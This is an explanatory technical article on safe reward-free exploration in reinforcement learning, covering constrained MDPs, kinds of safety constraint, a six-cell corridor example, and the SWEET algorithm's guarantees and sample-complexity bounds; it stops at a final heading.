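# Safe exploration without a task reward: constraints, guarantees and coverage

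## Exploring without a reward while obeying a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by acting and observing what follows. Normally the agent receives a reward after each action, a number that measures progress on its task, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible. In reward-free exploration, the agent gathers data about how its environment responds to actions without receiving a reward, and somebody sets the task afterwards. Safe reward-free exploration limits the harm the agent may do while gathering the data.

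Exploring without a reward under a safety limit suits cases where the task is hard to specify in advance, or where one environment will be used for many tasks. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) gives two examples. In autonomous driving, a reward for good driving is hard to specify, but the car must avoid catastrophe while it learns. In a cellular network, power consumption must stay within limits during exploration.

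An agent that may later face any task has to learn what every action does, but some actions do harm, so collecting good data conflicts with staying safe. How well designers can achieve both depends largely on what they know about the environment before exploration starts.

### States, policies and costs

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent acts in episodes of H steps and returns to the start after each one. A reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each state.

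A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. The value function V^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s until the end of the episode if it follows π. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities and the reward can therefore compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step. A policy is ε-optimal if its value at the start of the episode is within ε of the best possible.

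The running example is a corridor of six cells, where the agent starts every episode in cell 1 and can move left or right. Moving right from cell 3 takes the agent to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and drops it into a pit with probability 0.1. Falling into the pit incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode. Cells 4 to 6 are harmless, and the agent crosses from cell 3 to cell 4 at most once per episode. Counting the pit, the corridor has seven states and two actions.

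A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function c, separate from the reward, and a cost limit τ. In the standard version, the agent maximises expected reward among the policies whose expected total cost per episode is at most τ. In the corridor, a policy's expected cost is 0.1 times the probability that it attempts the crossing. A policy that always walks right has an expected cost of 0.1, and one that attempts the crossing in half of its episodes has an expected cost of 0.05.

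One could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but then a high enough reward would outweigh any harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) justifies keeping the two separate on the grounds that this stops agents from scoring well through harmful behaviour. That argument concerns agents with a reward. For agents without one, the separation is useful because the cost function and its limit still apply.

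Safe exploration also has stricter requirements than safe reinforcement learning in general. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), the difference is that every policy the agent tries along the way must be safe, as well as the final one. Stopping the interaction just before an unsafe state does not make a policy safe, because the policy must stay safe indefinitely. The paper assumes a reward, but this requirement concerns only the agent's behaviour, so it applies unchanged without one.

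### Two phases and one data set

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gave reward-free exploration its present form. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes. It chooses a policy for each episode based on the data so far, and it records states and actions but sees no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly designed by an adversary, and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the recorded data without acting again. The sample complexity is the number of episodes K needed to do this with probability at least 1 − δ.

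The agent cannot collect more data once the reward is revealed, so one data set has to serve every later reward. The crossing is irrelevant if the reward is in cell 2 of the corridor, but if the reward is in cell 6, the agent needs an estimate of how likely the crossing is to succeed, and it must have collected the data for that estimate beforehand.

A single data set can serve every reward function because the reward is used only in planning. The data are needed to estimate the transition probabilities, which are the same for every reward. The estimate is good enough if, for every policy and every reward function, the value computed from it is within ε/2 of the true value. The planner then chooses the policy with the highest estimated value. This policy's true value is at most ε/2 below its estimated value, which is at least as high as the estimated value of the optimal policy. The optimal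 policy's estimated value is in turn at most ε/2 below its true value, so the chosen policy is within ε of optimal.

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any state that no policy can reach with probability above ε/(2SH²), because such a state can hardly affect the value of any policy. This threshold is about 0.00007 for the corridor with H = 10 and ε = 0.1. An agent that walks right falls into the pit with probability 0.1, roughly 1,400 times the threshold, so the pit counts as a state to explore.

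For every state and every step, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, runs an existing learning algorithm on that reward, and adds the resulting policies to a pool. It then collects data by running policies drawn at random from the pool. The coverage guarantee is that no policy visits a state above the threshold and takes a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as this happens in the data. In the corridor, 2SAH is 280, so for each step at which a policy could be certain of attempting the crossing, at least one episode in 280 must contain an attempt at that step. This low rate is an early sign that coverage can be achieved within a limit on average cost.

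The number of episodes an agent needs grows in proportion to S, the number of states, when the reward is known, and in proportion to S² when it is not. In the lower-bound construction of Jin and colleagues, the extra factor arises because many states lead to about S possible next states with almost equal probabilities. A suitably chosen reward can expose an error in any of these probabilities, so the agent must learn the full distribution over next states for each of those states. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that an agent that knows its reward can concentrate on the transitions that lead to it.

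The lack of a reward matters for safety because the agent cannot ignore any part of the environment that it can reach, including the area around a pit. If it knew that its reward lay in cell 2, it would have no reason to go near the pit.

The number of extra episodes needed to explore without a reward depends on the class of environment. Wagenmaker and colleagues studied linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are a linear function of d known features of the state and action. Up to logarithmic factors, d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough without a reward, and d²H²/ε² are necessary even with one. Knowing the reward therefore reduces the worst-case number of episodes by at most powers of H and logarithmic factors. The factor S also disappears if the later reward comes from a limited set fixed in advance, a variant called reward-agnostic exploration.

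### What takes the place of the reward

Without a task reward, an agent needs another way to decide where to go. Most methods have it either seek out the actions whose effects it knows least about or try to spread its visits evenly over the states.

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, took the approach based on uncertainty. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, keeps a number E_h(s,a) for each state s, action a and step h. With high probability this number is at least as large as the error that the current data would cause in the value of any policy under any reward. In the undiscounted case it is

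E_h(s,a) = min{ H−h, (H−h)·√(2β/n) + Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,a)·max_b E_{h+1}(s′,b) }.

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, p̂ is the estimated transition probability, and β is a confidence term that grows only logarithmically with n. The square root measures the agent's uncertainty about this action. The sum adds its uncertainty about the states the action leads to, so uncertainty about later states raises E for the actions that lead to them. In each episode the agent takes the actions with the largest E, and stops once E at the starting state has fallen to ε/2, the accuracy the planning argument requires.

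Kaufmann and colleagues tested RF-UCRL on a chain of 31 states that resembles the corridor without its pit. The agent starts in the middle, episodes last 20 steps, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. An agent acting at random never reached the ends, while RF-UCRL visited the whole chain. Its value estimates were nearly as accurate as those of an agent that could sample any state at will.

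*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) replaces the term that shrinks like 1/√n with one that shrinks like 1/n. The square root comes from bounding the error of an average. The paper's algorithm, RF-Express, bounds the square of the error instead, which shrinks faster. A single visit then makes an action much less attractive, so the agent tends to try other actions before returning to it. The change removes a factor H from the number of episodes needed.

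For several years, nobody knew whether another factor of H could be removed. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that it cannot be when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The table gives the leading terms without constants and minor logarithms. RF-RL-Explore is Jin and colleagues' algorithm.

| Algorithm | Episodes when ε is small and δ fixed | Episodes when δ is small and ε fixed |
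|---|---|---|
| RF-RL-Explore | H⁵S²A/ε² | (H⁷S⁴A/ε)·log³(1/δ) |
| RF-UCRL | H⁴S²A/ε² | (H⁴SA/ε²)·log(1/δ) |
| RF-Express | H³S²A/ε² | (H³SA/ε²)·log(1/δ) |
| Minimum for any algorithm | H³S²A/ε² | (H²SA/ε²)·log(1/δ), proved for transitions that are the same at every step |

None of these results includes a safety limit. They are the standard for judging the safe methods, which must explore the same environments with some actions forbidden.

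The even-spread approach goes back to *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018). Let d(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s. The entropy of this distribution, −Σ d(s) log d(s), is largest when all shares are equal, so maximising it spreads visits as evenly as the environment allows. The paper's algorithm keeps a mixture of policies. In each round it estimates the current shares, builds a temporary reward that is high where visits are rare, finds a policy that does well on that reward, and adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight.

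Maximum entropy exploration is a popular way to collect data before a task exists. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) recasts it as a game in which one player predicts which states and actions the second will visit, and the second tries to surprise the first. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues (2026) compute the policy through repeated updates, without running each candidate policy and counting its visits. They tested this in deterministic grid worlds.

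Entropy is the weaker choice of objective for reaching the planning guarantee. Jin and colleagues showed that an exact maximiser would cover the environment about as well as their own exploration policy, but that an approximate one needs an error as small as 1/S, which raises the number of episodes to a multiple of S⁵. Ridel and Cohen get better coverage from a related objective, the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities. This sum falls without limit as any single probability approaches zero, so a policy that maximises it must give every reachable state some chance of a visit.

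### Why an unvisited hazard draws the agent in

The simplest version of the uncertainty approach gives the agent a bonus of 1/√n for an action it has taken n times and a bonus of 1 for an action it has never taken. Suppose the agent has moved right a hundred times from each of cells 1 and 2, but never from cell 3. Moving right again from cell 1 or 2 earns a bonus of 0.1, while moving right from cell 3, towards the pit, earns 1. Cells 4 to 6, beyond the pit, offer more uncollected bonuses. The agent therefore tries to cross immediately. RF-UCRL does the same, because its formula gives actions with n = 0 the largest possible value.

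Falling into the pit does little to reduce the agent's incentive to try the crossing again. The count goes up by one whether the agent lands in cell 4 or in the pit, so a fall lowers the bonus no more than a success does. The only deterrent is that the pit ends the episode, which cuts off any later bonuses. The agent must attempt the crossing a hundred times, with ten falls on average, before the bonus there drops to 0.1. With a bonus of 1/n the incentive is stronger still, since the bonus for the untried move is then 100 times that of the familiar ones instead of 10 times.

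An entropy objective gives the same result. Suppose the agent has divided its time equally among cells 1 to 3. Under the smoothed entropy that Hazan and colleagues use, with a smoothing constant of 0.001, each of those cells earns a temporary reward of about 0.1, while any state the agent has never visited, including the pit, earns about 6.9.

If the task turns out to lie in cell 6, the planner will need an estimate of the crossing probability, so the attraction is not a defect of these particular formulas. By ordinary sampling theory, estimating a probability of 0.1 to within 0.02, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 860 attempts, about 86 of which end in the pit. An agent that learns only from its own experience cannot get this estimate with fewer attempts.

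### Four kinds of safety requirement

Researchers define safe exploration using many different safety requirements. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations and mentions several more. For exploration, these formulations fall into four broad kinds. The survey covers agents that have a reward, but the constraints do not refer to it.

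An expected-cost constraint limits the average total cost of an episode: E[Σ c(s_h,a_h)] ≤ τ. This is the standard CMDP constraint, and Huang and colleagues impose it on the policy of every exploration episode. In the corridor, τ = 0.05 lets the agent attempt the crossing in half of its episodes. It then needs about 1,720 episodes to make its 860 attempts, and it still falls about 86 times. The limit reduces the average harm per episode, but not the total harm incurred in reaching a given accuracy.

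*SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to any limit above zero because it permits some violations and relies on an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk. In its experiments with rewarded agents, the level of violation needed for learning to progress ranged from around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on velocity tasks, so designers have no natural number to pick. When costs are never negative, τ = 0 means that unsafe events have probability zero. The objection has merit, but a zero limit can greatly restrict exploration. In the corridor, it rules out the crossing, so cells 4 to 6 stay unknown.

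A step-wise constraint limits the cost at every step, so low-cost steps cannot offset a high-cost one. Ten steps that cost 0.05 each have the same total as one step that costs 0.5, but a limit of 0.1 per step allows only the ten. The limit may also change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. It can apply either to the expected cost of a step or to the cost that actually occurs. If τ = 0.05 limits the expected cost, the agent may still attempt the crossing half of the time. If the actual cost must always stay within that limit, the agent may not attempt the crossing at all, because the pit has a cost of 1. Wachi and colleagues connect the limit on actual cost with planetary exploration and medical treatment.

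A limit on the failure probability caps the chance that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. In the corridor, this probability equals the expected cost, because the agent can fall only once and a fall costs exactly 1. Elsewhere the two can differ. If an agent enters a forbidden zone in 2 per cent of its episodes and stays for five steps each time, its failure probability is 0.02 but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. This agent satisfies a limit of 0.05 on the probability but violates the same limit on the expected number. The probability is never larger than the expected number, so a limit on the expected number guarantees the same limit on the probability. Designers often limit the expected number instead because the probability is hard to handle directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a suitable cost function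 can imply the probabilistic constraint but that the two are not equivalent.

Exploration runs for many episodes, so small risks add up. With a failure probability of 0.05 per episode, the chance of completing 100 independent episodes without a failure is about 0.6 per cent. If even one failure is unacceptable, the designer needs a safety limit that covers the whole exploration phase.

Returnability is the agent's ability to get back to where it came from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that the usual guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state some policy eventually reaches any other. Most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before they had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore defined safety as preserving returnability. By this definition, moving right from cell 3 is unsafe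 if the pit has no exit.

The corridor also shows how easy it is to overlook the problem when a model returns the agent to its starting point, here cell 1, after every fall. That reset is accurate for a simulated robot, but a real robot at the bottom of a pit cannot start another episode, so a method that relies on resets gives it no protection after the first fall.

An agent exploring under a safety limit needs to check both that a state is safe and that it can return from there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) demonstrated this with a simulated Mars rover in a 120 by 70 metre area with a crater. A version that checked safety but not the way back soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target and stopped exploring. A version that checked only the way back treated every state as reachable, including the dangerous slopes. The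 full method, with both checks, explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area.

### Harms that nobody named

Limits on expected cost, step cost and failure probability all assume that the harms have already been specified. Wachi and colleagues treat the cost function or the set of unsafe states as an input to the problem, and Huang and colleagues assume that the agent knows its cost function before it starts exploring. Suppose the designer of the corridor forgets to give the pit a cost. Every policy then has an expected cost of zero and satisfies every limit, so the agent will take the crossing as often as its bonus leads it to. A guarantee of zero violations would still be true, but it would not protect the agent from the pit.

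Omissions of this kind are more dangerous in reward-free exploration than elsewhere. An agent with a task spends most of its time where the task takes it, so it may never encounter a hazard far from that route. An agent that aims for coverage will visit every hazard it can reach, starting with those it knows least about.

A returnability requirement depends only on the environment's transitions, so it rules out a pit with no exit even if nobody marked the pit as unsafe. However, it misses any harm that leaves the agent able to return, such as when a robot breaks a window and then drives back to its charger.

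Richer ways of writing the specification help somewhat by letting designers state more. Wachi and colleagues mention temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and constraints written in ordinary language. However, someone still has to think of a harm before it can go into the specification.

### Why the agent cannot start from nothing

Even with a perfect cost function, an agent does not know in advance which actions lead to the cost. Suppose it must press one of two buttons that look alike. In one possible environment only the first button causes harm, and in another only the second does. The agent observes the same things in both environments until it presses a button, so it chooses the first button with the same probability p in both. It therefore causes harm with probability p in one environment and 1−p in the other. The larger of these is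 at least one half, so no algorithm can guarantee a probability of harm below one half in both environments.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In their version, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so the agent risks a permanent loss whether it tries an unknown action or avoids it. When there is no reward, coverage takes the place of the high reward. If the agent never presses a button, its data won't show what the button does, and the later task may require pressing it.

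The difficulty remains even if the agent may press neither button, because knowing that waiting is safe is already prior knowledge, and waiting teaches the agent nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) made this precise for an agent that receives rewards and can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an action whose effect it does not know. They consider T rounds in which every situation lies at distance T from anything familiar. Committing might bring a reward of 1 each time or a loss proportional to T. If the agent ever commits, it risks that loss, and if it never does, it may forgo T units of reward. Either way, its average shortfall does not vanish as T grows. An agent exploring without a reward must instead choose between risking a safety violation and leaving part of its environment permanently unexplored.

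*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that explores before the preferences over several objectives are specified, a setting closely related to reward-free exploration. The algorithm confines all violations to an initial estimation phase, after which every policy it runs is safe with high probability. The bound on the length of this unprotected phase contains the term H⁴S²A, so the phase can be long in a large environment.

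An agent that must be safe from its first step onward therefore needs some knowledge to tell the buttons apart. Existing methods rely on several kinds of knowledge, and some combine them.

- Errors are recoverable. The environment resets after each episode, or the agent can always find its way back. This makes trial and error tolerable but does not prevent any violation.
- The agent knows the constraint in full, including which actions in which states lead to harm. In the corridor it knows not to move right from cell 3. Nothing about safety is left for it to learn, and designers rarely have such complete knowledge.
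- Similar states behave similarly. If harm changes only gradually, measurements in states known to be safe say something about their neighbours. Ground that grows steeper gives a rover this kind of warning, whereas a pit that opens without any change in cell 2 or cell 3 does not.
- The agent can ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give it a mentor who demonstrates an action on request, and assume that advice for one situation holds approximately for similar ones. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when nothing is at stake, both the agent's added risk of catastrophe and its rate of questions fall towards zero. Without that condition, an agent that asks only occasionally is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The algorithm never observes a reward, so it works without one,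 but the agent learns to act as the mentor does, and that is no guarantee of coverage.
- The agent has a baseline policy, one known before exploration to satisfy the constraint with some slack κ to spare. Liaw and Plaut point out the two assumptions that make this useful: the cost of any single step has an upper bound, and the agent knows how large the slack is. It can then take untested actions with a small, calculable probability. In the corridor, staying in cells 1 to 3 costs nothing, so τ = 0.05 leaves a slack of 0.05. Even if the agent has to assume that the crossing always ends in the pit, it may attempt it in one episode out of twenty.

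## Starting from a policy known to be safe

Huang and colleagues developed SWEET (Safe reWard-frEe ExploraTion), a framework for an agent that has a baseline policy but no reward. The agent keeps the expected cost of every exploration episode within a set limit, yet collects enough data to plan for any later reward and to evaluate policies that would have broken the limit during exploration. This works because the limit applies to the average cost, so the agent can sometimes take a high-cost route if it keeps its cost low the rest of the time.

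### What the agent must know beforehand

The agent starts with a cost function c, a limit τ on an episode's expected total cost, a baseline policy π⁰ and the slack κ. The slack means that C(π⁰) ≤ τ − κ, where C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot compute any other policy's expected total cost. Huang and colleagues scale costs and rewards so that no episode's total exceeds 1. The corridor's cost already fits this scale, because a fall has cost 1 and ends the episode.

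The safety margin Δ is the distance between τ and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. The slack κ measures the same distance for the policy the agent already knows, so Δ is at least as large as κ. The planning phase may bring a different constraint with its own margin, and Δ_min is a lower bound on all margins that can occur. The rule for ending exploration uses both Δ and Δ_min, so the designer needs some estimate of them as well. For the corridor's baseline of staying in cells 1 to 3, with τ = 0.05, both κ and Δ are 0.05, though strictly κ must be slightly smaller than τ. The framework does not apply when the limit is zero, because no slack is possible.

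Huang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a safe baseline because many engineering systems already run on a solution verified as safe, such as a rule-based driving controller. They also suggest obtaining one by imitating expert demonstrations or by training a policy only to lower its cost. Unless the training happens in a simulator, though, the agent may violate the limit before safe exploration begins.

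SWEET guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs while exploring has an expected cost of at most τ. Huang and colleagues call this zero constraint violation, but because the constraint is on expected cost, an agent that meets it can still fall into the pit in a given episode.

### The exploration loop

SWEET relies on an uncertainty function U(π), computed from the data so far. With high probability, U(π) bounds the error in the estimated value of π for any reward or cost function whose totals stay within 1. SWEET needs a separate bound for each policy because it has to test each one against the limit, whereas RF-UCRL's measure of uncertainty assumes that the agent will keep choosing the least-known actions.

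The agent can use U to decide where to explore, because a policy with a large U would produce informative data. U also covers the cost function, so the true cost of a policy is at most its estimated cost Ĉ(π) plus U(π). The agent can compare this sum, a pessimistic estimate of the cost, with the limit.

Exploration repeats the following steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy, which is the baseline at first, and records the states and actions. Some versions replace the action at t chosen steps with a random one, each with probability ε₀. This changes the expected cost by at most ε₀t.
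2. It updates its estimate of the transition probabilities and recomputes U.
3. It builds the set of policies that it can currently certify as safe.
4. Within this set it finds the policy with the largest U, which becomes its next policy.

Without random actions, the safe set is

- only the baseline, {π⁰}, if Ĉ(π⁰) + U(π⁰) ≥ τ − κ̃;
- otherwise all policies π with Ĉ(π) + U(π) ≤ τ.

The constant κ̃ is smaller than κ. If the agent does take random actions, both thresholds drop by ε₀t to pay for them.

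The first case exists because, early in learning, there may be no policy that satisfies a pessimistic constraint. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this difficulty for agents with a reward. For an agent new to the corridor, U is far above 0.05 even for the policy of staying in cells 1 to 3, so that policy fails the test. The agent runs this baseline anyway because it is known from the outset to be safe.

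Running the baseline shrinks U(π⁰) until the baseline passes the test. Its pessimistic cost exceeds its true cost by at most 2U(π⁰), so with κ̃ = κ/2 it must pass once U(π⁰) falls below κ/4, which is 0.0125 in the corridor. The test requires the pessimistic cost to be at least κ̃ below the limit so that the safe set has room for other policies as soon as the baseline passes.

The agent stops exploring when the baseline has passed its test and no policy in the safe set has a U above a threshold T. Without the first condition, the agent could stop while the set still contained only the baseline, because U(π⁰) could fall below T before any other policy was added. The agent would then know very little about the rest of the environment.

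### Planning under a new reward and a new constraint

After exploration, the agent receives a reward function, a cost function c* and a limit τ*, all of which may be new to it. It computes the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost under c*, plus U, is at most τ*.

Suppose the reward is in cell 6 and the new limit is 0.15 falls per episode. The policy that always attempts the crossing has an expected cost of 0.1, but its estimated cost may be too high by as much as U, so it passes the new test once its U is below about 0.025. The agent can then recommend this policy, even though the exploration limit of 0.05 never allowed the agent to run it.

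Planning cautiously sacrifices some reward. The best policy that satisfies the new constraint may be exactly at the limit τ*, and the agent's pessimistic test would then reject it. Let 𝔘 be the largest U of any policy at the end of exploration, and let Δ* be the margin of the new constraint. The proof replaces the rejected policy with a mixture that follows the policy furthest below the limit in a fraction 3𝔘/Δ* of episodes and the rejected policy in the rest. The mixture passes the test and loses at most 3𝔘/Δ* in estimated reward. Errors in the estimated rewards add at most 2𝔘. The total loss stays within ε if 𝔘 ≤ εΔ_min/5, so allowing for narrower constraints requires better data. If ε and Δ_min are both 0.1, the model must be accurate to within 0.002 for every policy.

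A year earlier, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) showed in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that reward-free data can solve constrained problems. A cost function has the same mathematical form as a reward function, so data sufficient for planning with any reward are also sufficient for any cost. Their method first runs any reward-free exploration algorithm. It then repeatedly combines the objectives into a single weighted reward, plans for that reward, runs the resulting policy for one episode, and shifts the weights towards the constraints that policy missed. It outputs an even mixture of all the policies found. For m constraints, and without scaling totals to 1, this takes on the order of min{m,S}·H⁴SA/ε² episodes.

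No safety limit applies while the agent gathers these data, so in the corridor it could attempt the crossing in every episode. The policies it runs for one episode each during the second stage may also break the constraints, since only the final mixture has to come within ε of satisfying them. Miryoosefi and Jin's method therefore constrains only the finished policy, while SWEET also constrains the exploration.

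### Why safe data can describe policies that are too costly to run

When exploration stops, U is small for every policy in the safe set. But planning for an arbitrary reward requires U to be small for every policy, including those the agent could never certify as safe. The proof uses mixtures of policies to extend the bound from the safe set to all policies.

Let π¹ be the policy with the largest U of all, and suppose it lies outside the safe set. Consider an agent that decides at the start of each episode to run π¹ with probability γ and the baseline with probability 1 − γ. For every such mixture there is an ordinary policy that visits each state and takes each action equally often, so the mixture counts as a policy and is a candidate for the safe set. Two facts about it are important:

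- Its estimated cost is linear in γ: Ĉ(mixture) = γ·Ĉ(π¹) + (1 − γ)·Ĉ(π⁰).
- Its uncertainty is concave in γ, meaning that it is never below the corresponding average: U(mixture) ≥ γ·U(π¹) + (1 − γ)·U(π⁰).

At γ = 0, the sum of estimated cost and uncertainty is at most τ − κ̃, because the baseline has passed its test. At γ = 1, the sum is at most 2, because neither part needs to exceed 1. A straight line between these two values rises by at most 2 and must rise by at least κ̃ before it reaches τ, so it reaches τ at some γ₀ of at least κ̃/2.

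Concavity may lift the actual uncertainty above the straight line, so the mixture at γ₀ itself can fall outside the safe set. In that case some mixture with a smaller γ already has the uncertainty that the line predicts for γ₀, and it has a lower cost. Either way, the safe set contains a mixture whose U is at least γ₀·U(π¹). The stopping rule says that no policy in the set has a U above T. It follows that

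U(π¹) ≤ T/γ₀ ≤ 2T/κ̃.

The agent has thus bounded its error about a policy it may never run on its own. This step requires concavity, because without it a mixture could have a small U even if one of its policies had a large one.

For the corridor, κ̃ = 0.025 gives a bound of 80T. This is very pessimistic because it allows for a policy that is certain to incur the maximum cost, while the policy that always crosses has a cost of only 0.1. Once the estimates are good, γ₀ for this policy is close to one half, and its U is at most about 2T.

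Huang and colleagues then tighten the bound by repeating the argument. The first round establishes that U is fairly small for every policy, including the safest one in the environment. That policy can then replace the baseline in the argument, and its distance from the limit is roughly Δ instead of κ̃. Further rounds reduce the largest U to about 2T/Δ. The agent doesn't need to identify the safest policy, which is used only in the proof. SWEET can therefore set T in proportion to Δ, and a poor baseline does less harm than the first bound suggests.

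### The truncated value function

The mixing argument works only if U is concave and at most 1. Tabular-SWEET, the version for environments with a finite number of states, starts by giving each action a bonus b proportional to H/n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action. The 1/n comes from RF-Express. Adding up the bonuses that a policy expects to collect in an episode would give a linear, and therefore concave, function of γ. But for actions the agent has hardly tried, the sum can reach the thousands, which is larger than any possible error in a value between 0 and 1. The step that bounds the sum at γ = 1 by 2 would then no longer hold.

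The usual remedy is to clip the numbers at a maximum, and most algorithms do this separately for each action. Huang and colleagues average over the policy's actions first and clip afterwards. Their truncated value function is

Q̄_h(s,a) = b_h(s,a) + α·Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,a)·V̄_{h+1}(s′),

V̄_h(s) = min{ 1, Σ_a π(a|s)·Q̄_h(s,a) }.

Suppose a policy takes an unfamiliar action with a bonus of 5 a fifth of the time and otherwise takes a familiar action with a bonus of 0. Clipping each bonus at 1 before averaging gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while averaging first gives 0.2 × 5 = 1, which clipping leaves unchanged. The order matters for policies that randomise, and the best policy under a constraint often has to randomise. Huang and colleagues average first, which they say avoids underestimating the error, and they prove that the resulting function is concave and continuous.

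Tabular-SWEET uses α = 1 + 1/H and sets U(π) = 4√V̄, where V̄ is the truncated value at the start of the episode. The square root of a concave function is still concave, so the mixing argument applies. The algorithm needs no random actions, because rarely taken actions already have a large bonus.

The guarantee assumes that the agent can find the exact policy in the safe set that maximises U. This policy may be hard to compute. A set of policies on which a concave function stays below a limit is generally not convex, so standard convex optimisation methods do not apply directly.

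### Full coverage of the corridor, with falls

With τ = 0.05, the agent is at first allowed to attempt the crossing only very rarely. Suppose that in a share q of episodes it reaches a state where it might take an untried action. Then the truncated value is at least q, and U is at least 4√q. The safe set admits only policies with U ≤ 0.05, so q can be at most (0.05/4)², or one in 6,400. As the agent makes more attempts, U shrinks and the permitted share rises towards one half.

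At that rate the agent reaches cell 4 in 45 per cent of episodes and falls in 5 per cent. An agent without a limit could do both twice as often. The limit halves the rate at which the agent collects data from the far side, but the agent still explores the whole corridor.

The same holds in any environment that meets the assumptions. An episode's cost is at most 1, so the agent can run any policy, even one that incurs the maximum cost every time, in a share κ of its episodes and the baseline in the rest without exceeding τ on average. The restricted agent can therefore reach any state that an unrestricted agent can, and visit it at least κ times as often.

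SWEET can cover everything because it limits only the average cost. If the actual cost of every step were limited, mixing would not help. An average limit makes sense for moderate, repeatable harm, such as power consumption in a cellular network, but much less sense for Huang and colleagues' other example, autonomous driving, if the cost represents a crash.

### How many episodes exploration takes

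The bonuses that the agent can collect add up slowly. Huang and colleagues prove that the truncated values of the policies it runs, summed over all episodes, grow only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. U therefore cannot stay above a fixed threshold for long. This limits both the opening phase, in which the agent runs nothing but the baseline, and the phase that follows. The opening phase contributes a term proportional to 1/κ² and the rest a term proportional to 1/T². With T = Δ𝔘/2, the total for Tabular-SWEET is of the order of

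HSA·(S + log(1/δ))/(Δ²𝔘²) + HSA·(S + log(1/δ))/κ².

𝔘 is SWEET's target accuracy, which depends on what the later task requires. The table shows three cases and omits constants and logarithms. The last column sets ε, κ, Δ and Δ_min to 0.1 wherever a limit applies and compares the result with exploration that has no limit.

| Where a safety limit applies | Episodes | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | HS²A/ε² | 1 |
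| In exploration only | (HS²A/Δ²)·(1/ε² + 1/κ²) | 200 |
| In exploration and planning | (HS²A/Δ²)·(1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²) | 10,100 |

The first row equals the minimum that Ridel and Cohen proved. The power of H differs only because Huang and colleagues scale the total reward to 1.

These formulas describe how the number of episodes grows and are not suitable as a schedule. The proof's bound on the opening phase has a constant of about 330,000. For the corridor with κ = 0.05 and H = 10, this phase alone could last 18 billion episodes, even without the logarithms and the second factor S. Measuring the crossing at the permitted rate requires about 1,720 episodes according to ordinary sampling theory.

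Low-rank-SWEET handles environments with too many states to list individually. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of moving from one state to another is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. The agent must learn the features of each state and action by choosing from a finite set of candidates that contains the true ones, whereas in the linear MDPs that Wagenmaker and colleagues studied, it already knows them.

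To learn features, the agent needs to see all actions, so Low-rank-SWEET does use random ones. It takes them at two steps per episode with probability κ/6 each, which uses up at most a third of the slack. The number of episodes is of the order of

H³d⁴A²·log(1/δ)/(κ²Δ²𝔘²) + H³d⁴A²·log(1/δ)/κ⁴.

The slack now appears in the leading term. A smaller κ allows fewer random actions, so the agent needs more episodes to see each one. With all four quantities at 0.1 and a constraint in planning, the leading term is a million times as large as it is without any limits. The unconstrained term, H³d⁴A²/ε², was still an advance in 2022. According to Huang and colleagues, the earlier algorithm FLAMBE needed H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰.

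### Does safety cost "nearly no additional" episodes?

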